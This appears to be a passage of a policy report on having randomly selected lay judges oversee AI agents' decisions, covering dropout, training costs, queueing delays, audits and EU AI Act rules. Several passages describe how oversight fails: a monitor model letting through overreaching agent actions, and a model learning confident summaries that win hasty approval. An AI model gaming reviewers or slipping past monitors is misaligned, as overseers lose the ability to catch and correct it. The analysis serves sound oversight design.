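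People who turn down invitations to mini-publics often doubt that the process would have any effect, and fewer see it as manipulation by elites, according to a blog summary of research (Jacquet, 2023). A scheme whose verdicts can stop an AI's action might persuade some of the doubters. People who suspect manipulation may be harder to win over, especially if the invitation comes from an AI company. People often distrust invitations from governments too, including the people whom organisers find hardest to reach (Bechtold and Gangl, 2024). Compulsory service would avoid most of these problems, as it does for juries, but it would need a law.

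### Who drops out

Some people accept a place and then drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compared dropout rates across 25 assemblies, three in the United States and 22 in Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less secure housing and people with the least education dropped out more often than others. The researchers suggest that illness, a sudden shift at work or a cancelled babysitter is harder to overcome for someone with less money.

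Assemblies choose alternates to replace missing members. Some organisers select an entire second panel and pay its members to attend on the first day. Assos and colleagues developed an algorithm designed to cover absences with fewer alternates.

1. It uses records of past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, based on characteristics such as age and housing.
2. It simulates 300 versions of the first day, with different members missing in each.
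3. It picks the set of alternates that, on average over those versions, brings the panel closest to its quotas.

The researchers trained the algorithm on records from seven assemblies, because the other records were too inconsistent, and tested it mainly on the three American ones. In simulations that assumed the estimated dropout rates were correct, having half as many alternates as panel members worked as well as choosing replacements from the whole pool once the dropouts were known. By that measure, an organiser who now pays one alternate for every panel member could pay half as many alternates.

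The results were less clear for people who actually dropped out. The algorithm did best in one of the three assemblies. A simpler version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did better in the other two, though only one person had left one of those assemblies. The dropout predictions were accurate for only one assembly. Better records would probably improve the estimates, but there is little evidence so far that the estimates help in practice.

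*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) raises two further problems with the earlier method. That method assumes that members drop out independently, but an event such as a storm may make several drop out together. It also involves no lottery, so some volunteers are certain to be chosen, which weakens the main argument for sortition. The new method selects a panel that should stay balanced after people leave, and lets organisers limit how high or low anyone's chance of selection can be. Tighter limits make the final panel somewhat less representative.

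A single absence would matter less in a scheme for judging AI decisions than in an assembly, since another judge can take the case. But if some groups of judges leave sooner than others, the mix of judges would still change over time. Suppose a fifth of new judges are under 30, and they stay half as long as everyone else. They will make up only 11% of the judges at any one time. To keep their share at a fifth, the organiser would have to make a third of all new judges under 30, and would pay to train more people who soon leave.

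Replacing people one at a time can also mean departing from the lottery. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a long-running British panel whose members all lived within 90 minutes of central Manchester. The organisers chose the original members by lot, but when changes in members' lives left gaps, they filled seven places through market research recruitment aimed at the missing characteristics. This restored the panel's balance on those characteristics, although the new members had not been selected through the same lottery.

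### Thirteen hours of preparation

Khan and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they prepared judges for their short-story experiments. They began with 30 fluent English speakers whom a recruitment company had vetted for general reasoning ability. In the first week, each recruit judged 24 fairly easy questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each one. In the second week, each judged 24 harder questions about stories without seeing the answers. The researchers then kept 21 people, who spent one to two hours practising how to state their confidence accurately.

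Khan and colleagues introduced that last step, an online calibration game, to replace a score that rewarded honest statements of confidence. The score had confused recruits, and many concluded that they should always claim to be as certain as possible. A scheme that calls extra judges when the first is unsure depends on the first judge reporting confidence accurately, so it would need similar practice.

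At the working figure of ten minutes per question, 48 questions take eight hours. Thirty recruits therefore spend 240 hours, and an average of 1.5 hours of calibration practice for 21 people adds 31.5. Dividing the total by the 21 who remain gives

(30 × 8 + 21 × 1.5) / 21 ≈ 13 hours per retained judge

About 3.4 of those hours went on the nine people who were sent home. At $35 an hour, preparing one judge costs about $450. Preparing one judge would take 9.5 hours if each question took seven minutes, and 22 hours if each took 18 minutes.

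Thirteen hours of preparation add 54% to the time spent by someone who judges for 24 hours, but about 1% for someone who judges for 1,000 hours. The table applies this calculation to the staged panel of two or three judges described earlier, which needs about 1.35 million hours of judging a year for 10,000 cases a day.

| Hours each judge serves | Added by preparation | Judges to prepare per year | Hours of preparation per year |
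|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 54% | 56,000 | 730,000 |
| 120 | 11% | 11,000 | 146,000 |
| 460 | 3% | 2,900 | 38,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1,350 | 17,500 |

Very short service also multiplies the work of recruitment. If 30% of recruits fail the selection, an organiser needs 80,000 recruits a year to get 56,000 judges. If 4% of the people invited volunteer, and the organiser chooses one volunteer in four, it must send eight million letters a year. Service of 460 hours would reduce this to about 420,000 letters.

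These figures depend on how long judges stay. If a tenth of part-time judges leave each month, the average judge serves for about 380 hours and preparation adds a little over 3%. If half leave each month, the average falls to about 77 hours and preparation adds 17%, even if everyone signed up for a year.

### How long judges should serve

Short terms keep judges close to the public they are supposed to represent. New judges haven't grown used to approving AI decisions, and they don't depend on the work for a living. They are also harder to manipulate. If the same few thousand people judged an AI's debates for years, training could shape its arguments to their tastes.

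Long terms spread each judge's preparation time over more debates and let judges become good at the job. But they would also make judges semi-professional. Someone who has judged 6,000 debates is no longer a typical member of the public, and may come to share the assumptions of the company staff who write the instructions.

Existing institutions ask lay people to serve for very different lengths of time. An American juror who serves for three six-hour days gives 18 hours, so 13 hours of preparation would add 72%. Courts instead give jurors brief instructions and have a judge run the trial. Magistrates in England and Wales are expected to serve for at least five years. At the minimum of 13 days a year, that comes to 390 hours, and the same preparation would add only 3%. Members of Ostbelgien's standing council, which *The New Mathematics of Democracy* describes as the first permanent citizens'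 council with power to set an agenda, serve for 18 months. A third of them leave every six months, so newcomers always serve alongside experienced members.

None of this shows that experience makes lay people more accurate. Courts seldom learn for certain whether a verdict was right, so a magistrate's long service is poor evidence of skill. Practice seems to make court staff faster, but it may have made reviewers of AI-written code more lenient.

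Saving preparation time is a good reason to avoid terms of a few days, but a weak reason to keep judges for many years. Extending service from 24 hours to 460 cuts the preparation overhead from 54% to 3%, while going from 460 hours to 1,000 saves less than two further percentage points. A term of about a year, with a twelfth of the judges replaced each month, would therefore capture nearly all of the saving. Anyone who wants judges to stay longer would have to show that their verdicts keep improving, and could test this by planting errors for the judges to find.

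### Selecting for skill

Preparing lay judges to judge better can also make them less representative. Khan and colleagues avoided choosing people by their accuracy on hard questions, because a real overseer often won't know the right answers. Instead, they removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the consensus, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality. They later found that ranking the recruits by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

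That result came from questions with clear answers, which most judges got right. On a question that most people get wrong, the same filter would remove the people who got it right. It is even less suitable for questions about what is acceptable. Suppose 30% of recruits think an AI should never make a purchase without asking, and they disagree with the other recruits only because of this view. Removing the quarter of recruits who agree least with the others would cut this group's share from 30% to under 7%. The remaining judges would agree with one another more often, and the developer could mistake this for reliability.

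Rating people by how well they write is likely to favour the educated. A company's choice of raters can also favour them, even without a test of judgment. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes the people who compared AI answers for a 2022 study by Anthropic. The company mainly hired Americans with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and selected the most prolific, but didn't filter them by agreement. Of these raters, 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

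Organisers could reduce the conflict by setting a minimum standard on questions with known answers and applying the quotas after the test. This takes more time if some groups pass less often. Preparation takes about 13 hours per retained judge at a pass rate of 70%, and 17.5 hours at 50%, because one person is then turned away for each one who stays. If a fifth of the judges came from a group with the lower rate, the average would rise by less than an hour. Protecting representativeness on recorded characteristics therefore takes fairly little extra time. But people who pass a reasoning test may still think differently from people of the same age and education who fail it.

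There is little reason to test reasoning so strictly in judges who decide questions of value. A developer could keep a group of tested judges for questions of fact and a broader group for questions about what is acceptable. Many cases, such as whether an AI took a reasonable risk with a customer's money, involve both kinds of question and would need judges from both groups.

### Judges who ask an AI

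A judge who has lost interest can now hand the work to a chatbot. Whoever hired the judge then pays a human rate for an AI system's verdict, possibly from the same model the judge was hired to check. If a developer trains a model to predict human verdicts, these answers also contaminate its training data.

The best measurement so far suggests that AI-assisted submissions are rare on at least one good platform, Prolific, which pays people to take part in online research. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific participants who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched them with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over that period. Most of the 408 (68%) had used it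 for a submission at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

The true rate could be higher, because the researchers could not see these people's use of other AI services, which about three quarters of them used more than once a month. It could also be lower, because the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT, and they may delegate less.

Earlier estimates of AI use ranged from 0% to 35%, and some platforms are far worse. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey in summer 2025 and looked for signs such as copying a question and pasting in an answer. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm their suspicions. They also counted anyone who had help with a single written answer, which partly explains why their figure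 for Prolific is higher.

If each judge on a panel of three independently has a 1% chance of delegating a case to an AI, the AI supplies most of the votes on about one panel in 3,400. At 8%, it does so on 1.8% of panels, and at 83.7%, on 93%. A developer who recruited from a platform with the highest of these rates would have an AI deciding most cases.

Even the 1% figure may be too low for judging debates. Sehgal and colleagues found that people used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid tasks, as judging would be under a scheme that pays $35 an hour for reading and written explanations. They also found little to discourage it, since researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted work, including all 60 submissions where the instructions had clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record. About half of the assisted work involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's optional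 detector doesn't check these, so it wouldn't check a judge's verdict for one debater or the other.

AI use is hard to detect by other means. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's surveys were no faster than other people, so a minimum time would not have caught them. Only 67% of them answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because they clicked through the multiple-choice parts without reading. When the researchers disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. On Prolific, none of the 50 people who were simply asked not to use AI showed signs of using it, but with so few people this could be chance.

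Using writing style to detect AI-written explanations risks punishing honest lay judges, who could lose the job for writing unusually polished ones. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online said they had seen some produced by AI, and their most common clue was the writing style. Nearly 39% of the 44 had rejected work because of such suspicions, and the same share had blocked workers.

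A few people do most of the delegating, so a record of each judge's work is more useful than a check on each answer. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, removing the most frequent 5% of users would have cut the rate from 1% to 0.4%. Planted cases could help to identify such people if the cases contain errors that popular chatbots miss but attentive readers catch. This works better with longer terms, because each judge sees more planted cases and a pattern is easier to notice. If one case in six is planted, a judge who serves for 24 hours sees about 24 planted cases out of 144, while one who serves for a year sees about 460.

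Judging in a supervised room would prevent most delegation. It would also bring back the travel and venue costs that make assemblies expensive, and make attendance harder for the people who already drop out of assemblies most often.

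## When AI decisions come faster than people can judge them

A scheme can have enough trained judges and still reach its verdicts too late. Suppose an AI travel agent finds a fare that the airline will hold for 15 minutes. If a judge needs 10 minutes to assess the purchase and the case waits more than 5 minutes for an available judge, the fare will be gone before the verdict.

Some ways of reducing judges' total working time delay the verdict. Five judges working at the same time deliver a verdict in ten minutes. If they vote one after another and stop once three agree, the panel needs an average of only 3.4 judges, but the verdict takes an average of 34 minutes.

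### Approval, audit and standing rules

A lay verdict can take effect at three points. When approval is required, the AI waits for the verdict before it acts. In an audit, people judge the action afterwards, and the company corrects any mistake. With a standing rule, people judge a whole class of actions in advance.

In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a software design that combines human approval with standing rules. At certain checkpoints, the program pauses until a person gives permission. Everywhere else, the AI agents can act within a "behavioral envelope", a set of limits that people write beforehand and separate software enforces.

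| | Approval | Audit and correction | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the verdict | Before the opportunity passes | Before the damage becomes permanent | Before the AI starts making decisions of this kind |
| Harm while people deliberate | Whatever waiting costs | The AI repeats its mistake | The old rule, or a temporary ban, stays in force |
| Decisions it suits | Rare, serious and irreversible | Frequent and reversible | Frequent, similar and foreseeable |

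The longer an audit takes, the more harm a faulty AI does in the meantime. If an AI decides 1,000 refund requests an hour and wrongly refuses 1% of them, 720 customers are left without their money if the audit takes three days to correct the fault, compared with 30 if it takes three hours. The company can still pay them all if it goes back through its records instead of correcting only the cases that people judged.

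Standing rules add no delay to individual decisions, but they can take months to write. The French climate convention took nine months. In that time, an AI that makes 100,000 decisions of a disputed kind each day would make about 27 million. A temporary ban on such decisions would prevent the good ones as well as the bad.

### Reversibility as the main test

Approval makes the most sense for irreversible actions, which seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example), and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. One of Anthropic's own models classified each action separately, with little information about what the customers' systems did next.

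Even 0.8% of decisions is too many for people to approve at the largest scale. For a system that makes a billion decisions a day, that means eight million cases and 1.3 million hours of judging daily. But most emails do no harm, so a scheme could reserve approval for actions that are both irreversible and serious. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a similar division. Automated policy would handle low-risk, reversible actions, and people would review those that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar. Reviewers would also have the authority to stop an agent or roll back its work.

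The automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent already uses reversibility in this way. According to Anthropic, the agent can edit files inside a project without a check, because programmers' tools keep earlier versions. A second model, instead of a person, reviews riskier actions. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, and it asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. In Anthropic's tests, the second model wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so users rarely have to wait, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

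Designers can also make more actions reversible. An AI could hold each outgoing email for half an hour, or book a refundable fare and let people judge the booking the same day. Refundable fares cost more, and the judges must still finish before the refund period ends.

Waiting for people to judge a decision can cause irreversible harm. If an AI dispatches ambulances, someone could die during ten minutes of deliberation, although a wrong dispatch can't be undone either. Standing rules and later audits suit such decisions better than having judges approve each one in advance.

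### How many judges must be on duty

The number of judges busy at any moment is the number of cases arriving per hour multiplied by the hours each case takes. If an AI refers 600 cases an hour and each takes one person ten minutes, then

600 × 1/6 = 100 judges

are busy at every moment. With twelve judges per case, the number is 1,200.

A scheme with exactly 100 judges on duty would fail, because cases don't arrive at even intervals. Time lost when judges are idle can't be recovered later, so the queue keeps growing. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply standard queueing theory to people who review AI output. For a single judge, their formula for the average wait before judging begins is

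W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × t

Here ρ is the share of time the judge is busy, t is the average time per case, and c² measures how much that time varies from case to case. If every case takes exactly ten minutes, c² is zero. The average wait is then 20 minutes for a judge who is busy 80% of the time, 45 minutes at 90%, and more than eight hours at 99%.

Occasional long cases make the wait much longer. Suppose nine cases in ten take five minutes and the tenth takes 55. The average is still ten minutes, but a judge who is busy 90% of the time now has a queue of almost two and a half hours.

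A large pool of judges handles the load far better, because each case can go to whichever judge is free first. The following figures come from the standard formula for a shared queue. They assume that cases arrive at random at a rate of 600 an hour and that judging times vary widely around ten minutes.

| Judges on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | 100% | Grows without limit |
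| 101 | 99% | 9 minutes |
| 105 | 95% | 1 minute |
| 110 | 91% | 14 seconds |

Ten spare judges are therefore enough for ordinary fluctuations, but not for a surge. If referrals double for one hour, perhaps because a storm cancels flights, 110 judges end the hour with 540 cases waiting. The last of these waits 49 minutes, and the backlog takes nine hours to clear.

Larger panels add a further delay, because the verdict isn't complete until the slowest member finishes. With the same variation in judging times, the slowest of twelve judges takes 31 minutes on average.

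Keeping 100 judges working day and night takes 876,000 hours a year. If each judge works 460 hours a year, that requires about 1,900 part-time judges and costs $31 million a year at $35 an hour. Using twelve judges per case instead of one would require about 23,000 people and cost $368 million. Breaks and spare capacity would add to both the headcount and the cost.

The single-judge version takes 2,400 hours a day, less than 50% more than the random sample of 10,000 cases. But someone has to be awake to judge a case referred at four in the morning, whereas people can judge the sample at any time. Judges in other time zones could cover the night, though a panel drawn from several continents may not resemble the public that the AI serves.

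A backlog may also make judges less careful. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every minute spent on one case delays all the cases behind it. A reviewer who takes that delay into account will let more cases through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. Bartolucci and Vivo derived this result mathematically and did not observe real reviewers. A scheme could guard against this effect by hiding the queue's length from the judges.

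In the same model, tools that speed up review can lengthen the wait. Suppose an AI summary cuts a ten-minute check to four minutes, but one case in 20 then needs an hour of correction. The average review time falls to seven minutes, but if a judge receives three cases an hour, the average wait rises from five minutes to more than eight. At 5.4 cases an hour, the wait falls from 45 minutes to 27, because the time saved matters more when the judge is almost overloaded.

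### How software developers oversee fast agents

Software developers have more experience than anyone else supervising agents that work faster than they do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at work, most daily, and 12 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

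The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and did most of their supervision before or after. They set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and agreed on a plan with the agent before it wrote any code. Afterwards they reviewed the result, which was the kind of oversight they discussed most. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, and one developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

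Developers reviewed code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Developers also had to reread everything after an agent fixed a fault, because it might have changed something elsewhere.

Participants in a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues took shortcuts to keep up with AI agents. Many assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. They skimmed summaries and looked for anything odd. On unfamiliar subjects they tended to trust the agent, and one had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations and think some may be worth keeping, but they did not measure how many errors got through.

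*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that shares one author with the interview study, is more pessimistic. It argues that agents produce material faster than people can meaningfully review it, and that relying on agents weakens the skills a reviewer needs. If a developer treats every approval as a sign of good work during training, even a hasty one, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without careful review.

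The paper proposes slowing people down at important moments. Reviewers might record their own opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, or have to verify a consequential step before the agent can take it. Agents could also submit related actions for review in one batch. The paper concedes that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. It also argues that better explanations won't solve the problem, because tired people seldom read explanations closely and the explanations can be wrong.

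Anthropic's usage data give some reason to hope that people can oversee an agent without approving each step. New users of its coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. The data do not show whether users intervened at the right moments.

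### What carries over to lay judges

Reviewing plans, which the developers preferred, also suits lay judges fairly well. A lay judge who can't read code may still be able to say whether an agent should contact a customer's employer or spend more than €200. One verdict on a plan can cover hundreds of steps, and it comes early enough to change what the agent does. Somebody must then check that the agent followed the plan, since the developers often just assumed that it had. Software could do part of this by comparing the plan with a log of the agent's actions.

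Lay judges lack the expertise that lets developers run a test, restart the agent or notice that a file looks wrong. Developers trusted agents mainly on unfamiliar subjects, and most subjects are unfamiliar to a lay judge. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the difficulties they found to be worse for people who understand agents less well.

Lay judges have one advantage over the developers, who wanted the finished code and so had a reason to approve it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that overseers not benefit from the output they approve. People chosen by lot would usually meet that condition, as long as their pay didn't depend on how fast they reviewed decisions.

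### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while the systems are in use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

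These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A travel agent's AI would probably fall outside both groups.

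Article 14 does not say that a person must approve every decision. It comes close in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The legislators spelled out prior approval there, so they presumably did not require it everywhere else. The article's use of the word "reverse" also suggests that some corrections may come after the system has produced its output.

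After-the-fact review could therefore satisfy Article 14 if the decision can still be reversed when the reviewer sees it. A contributor to the Commission forum discussion *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* proposes this test. Although most companies' records can show that somebody overrode a decision, few can show that the action was still reversible at that moment.

Sampled review is harder to defend on its own. If people judge one decision in 100,000, and do so weeks later, nobody can override the other 99,999. Letting the AI act on predicted verdicts has the same weakness, because a model makes the predictions and the law requires oversight by natural persons. Sampling would be easier to defend if staff also monitored the system and could stop it, and if the people affected could quickly get a decision reversed. This might be enough for a rejected job application if the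 employer keeps the post open.

Official guidance on such questions is still limited. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised technical standards are presumed to comply, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies also can't escape the duties by adding a reviewer, because under Commission guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk.

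Another obstacle to using lay judges is that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. An organiser can train people drawn by lot and a company can give them authority, but whether they are competent would depend on the question. It is easier to argue that they are competent to judge whether a refusal was fair than whether a scan shows a tumour.

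### Slowing AI to the pace of its judges

If the judges can't keep up, the AI could wait for them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that where reviewers' capacity grows slowly and anyone can easily add output, review becomes a formality once the volume stays above capacity. It proposes limiting what enters review. Reid and colleagues would apply this to agents by setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when cases exceed it, delaying the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

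Slowing an AI also limits the damage it can do before an audit. If the system that wrongly refuses 1% of refund requests handled 100 an hour instead of 1,000, it would wrongly refuse 72 customers instead of 720 during a three-day delay. A company is also more likely to notice that it can't review its AI's work properly when decisions pile up in a queue than when reviewers approve them carelessly.

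Waiting for a person to judge every action would remove much of what makes AI useful. Half of the turns taken by Anthropic's coding agent last less than about 45 seconds. An agent that worked for 45 seconds and then waited ten minutes for a verdict would be working 7% of the time. The 4,000 part-time judges in the earlier comparison could make 30,000 judgments a day, so a system that makes a billion decisions a day would drop to 30,000 if each one needed a judgment. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

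Each argument is right for some actions, and a rough calculation can show which. Suppose 0.1% of one type of payment are harmful, each harmful one costs $10,000, and judges catch 65% of them. Waiting for a verdict then prevents an average loss of $6.50 per payment. Each judgment costs about $5.80, so waiting is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than 70 cents. If each harmful payment costs $1 million instead, the average saving is $650, and a delay of several hours may be acceptable. Both savings would be smaller if judges also blocked some good payments.

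Someone still has to decide which actions wait. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that an AI making this choice can make the same kind of mistakes the review was meant to catch, and that people making it use up the time the limit was meant to protect. The paper looks for limits that don't depend on judging content. One example would be a fixed hourly quota of referrals for each company, but this would delay urgent cases along with trivial ones.

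Companies also have little reason to slow down alone, because customers can move to a faster competitor. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage, but it would also slow down companies whose systems rarely fail.

If no judge reaches a case in time, refusing is the safer default for a large payment, since the customer can usually try again. When the decision is whether to send an ambulance, the AI should send it and have the decision audited later.
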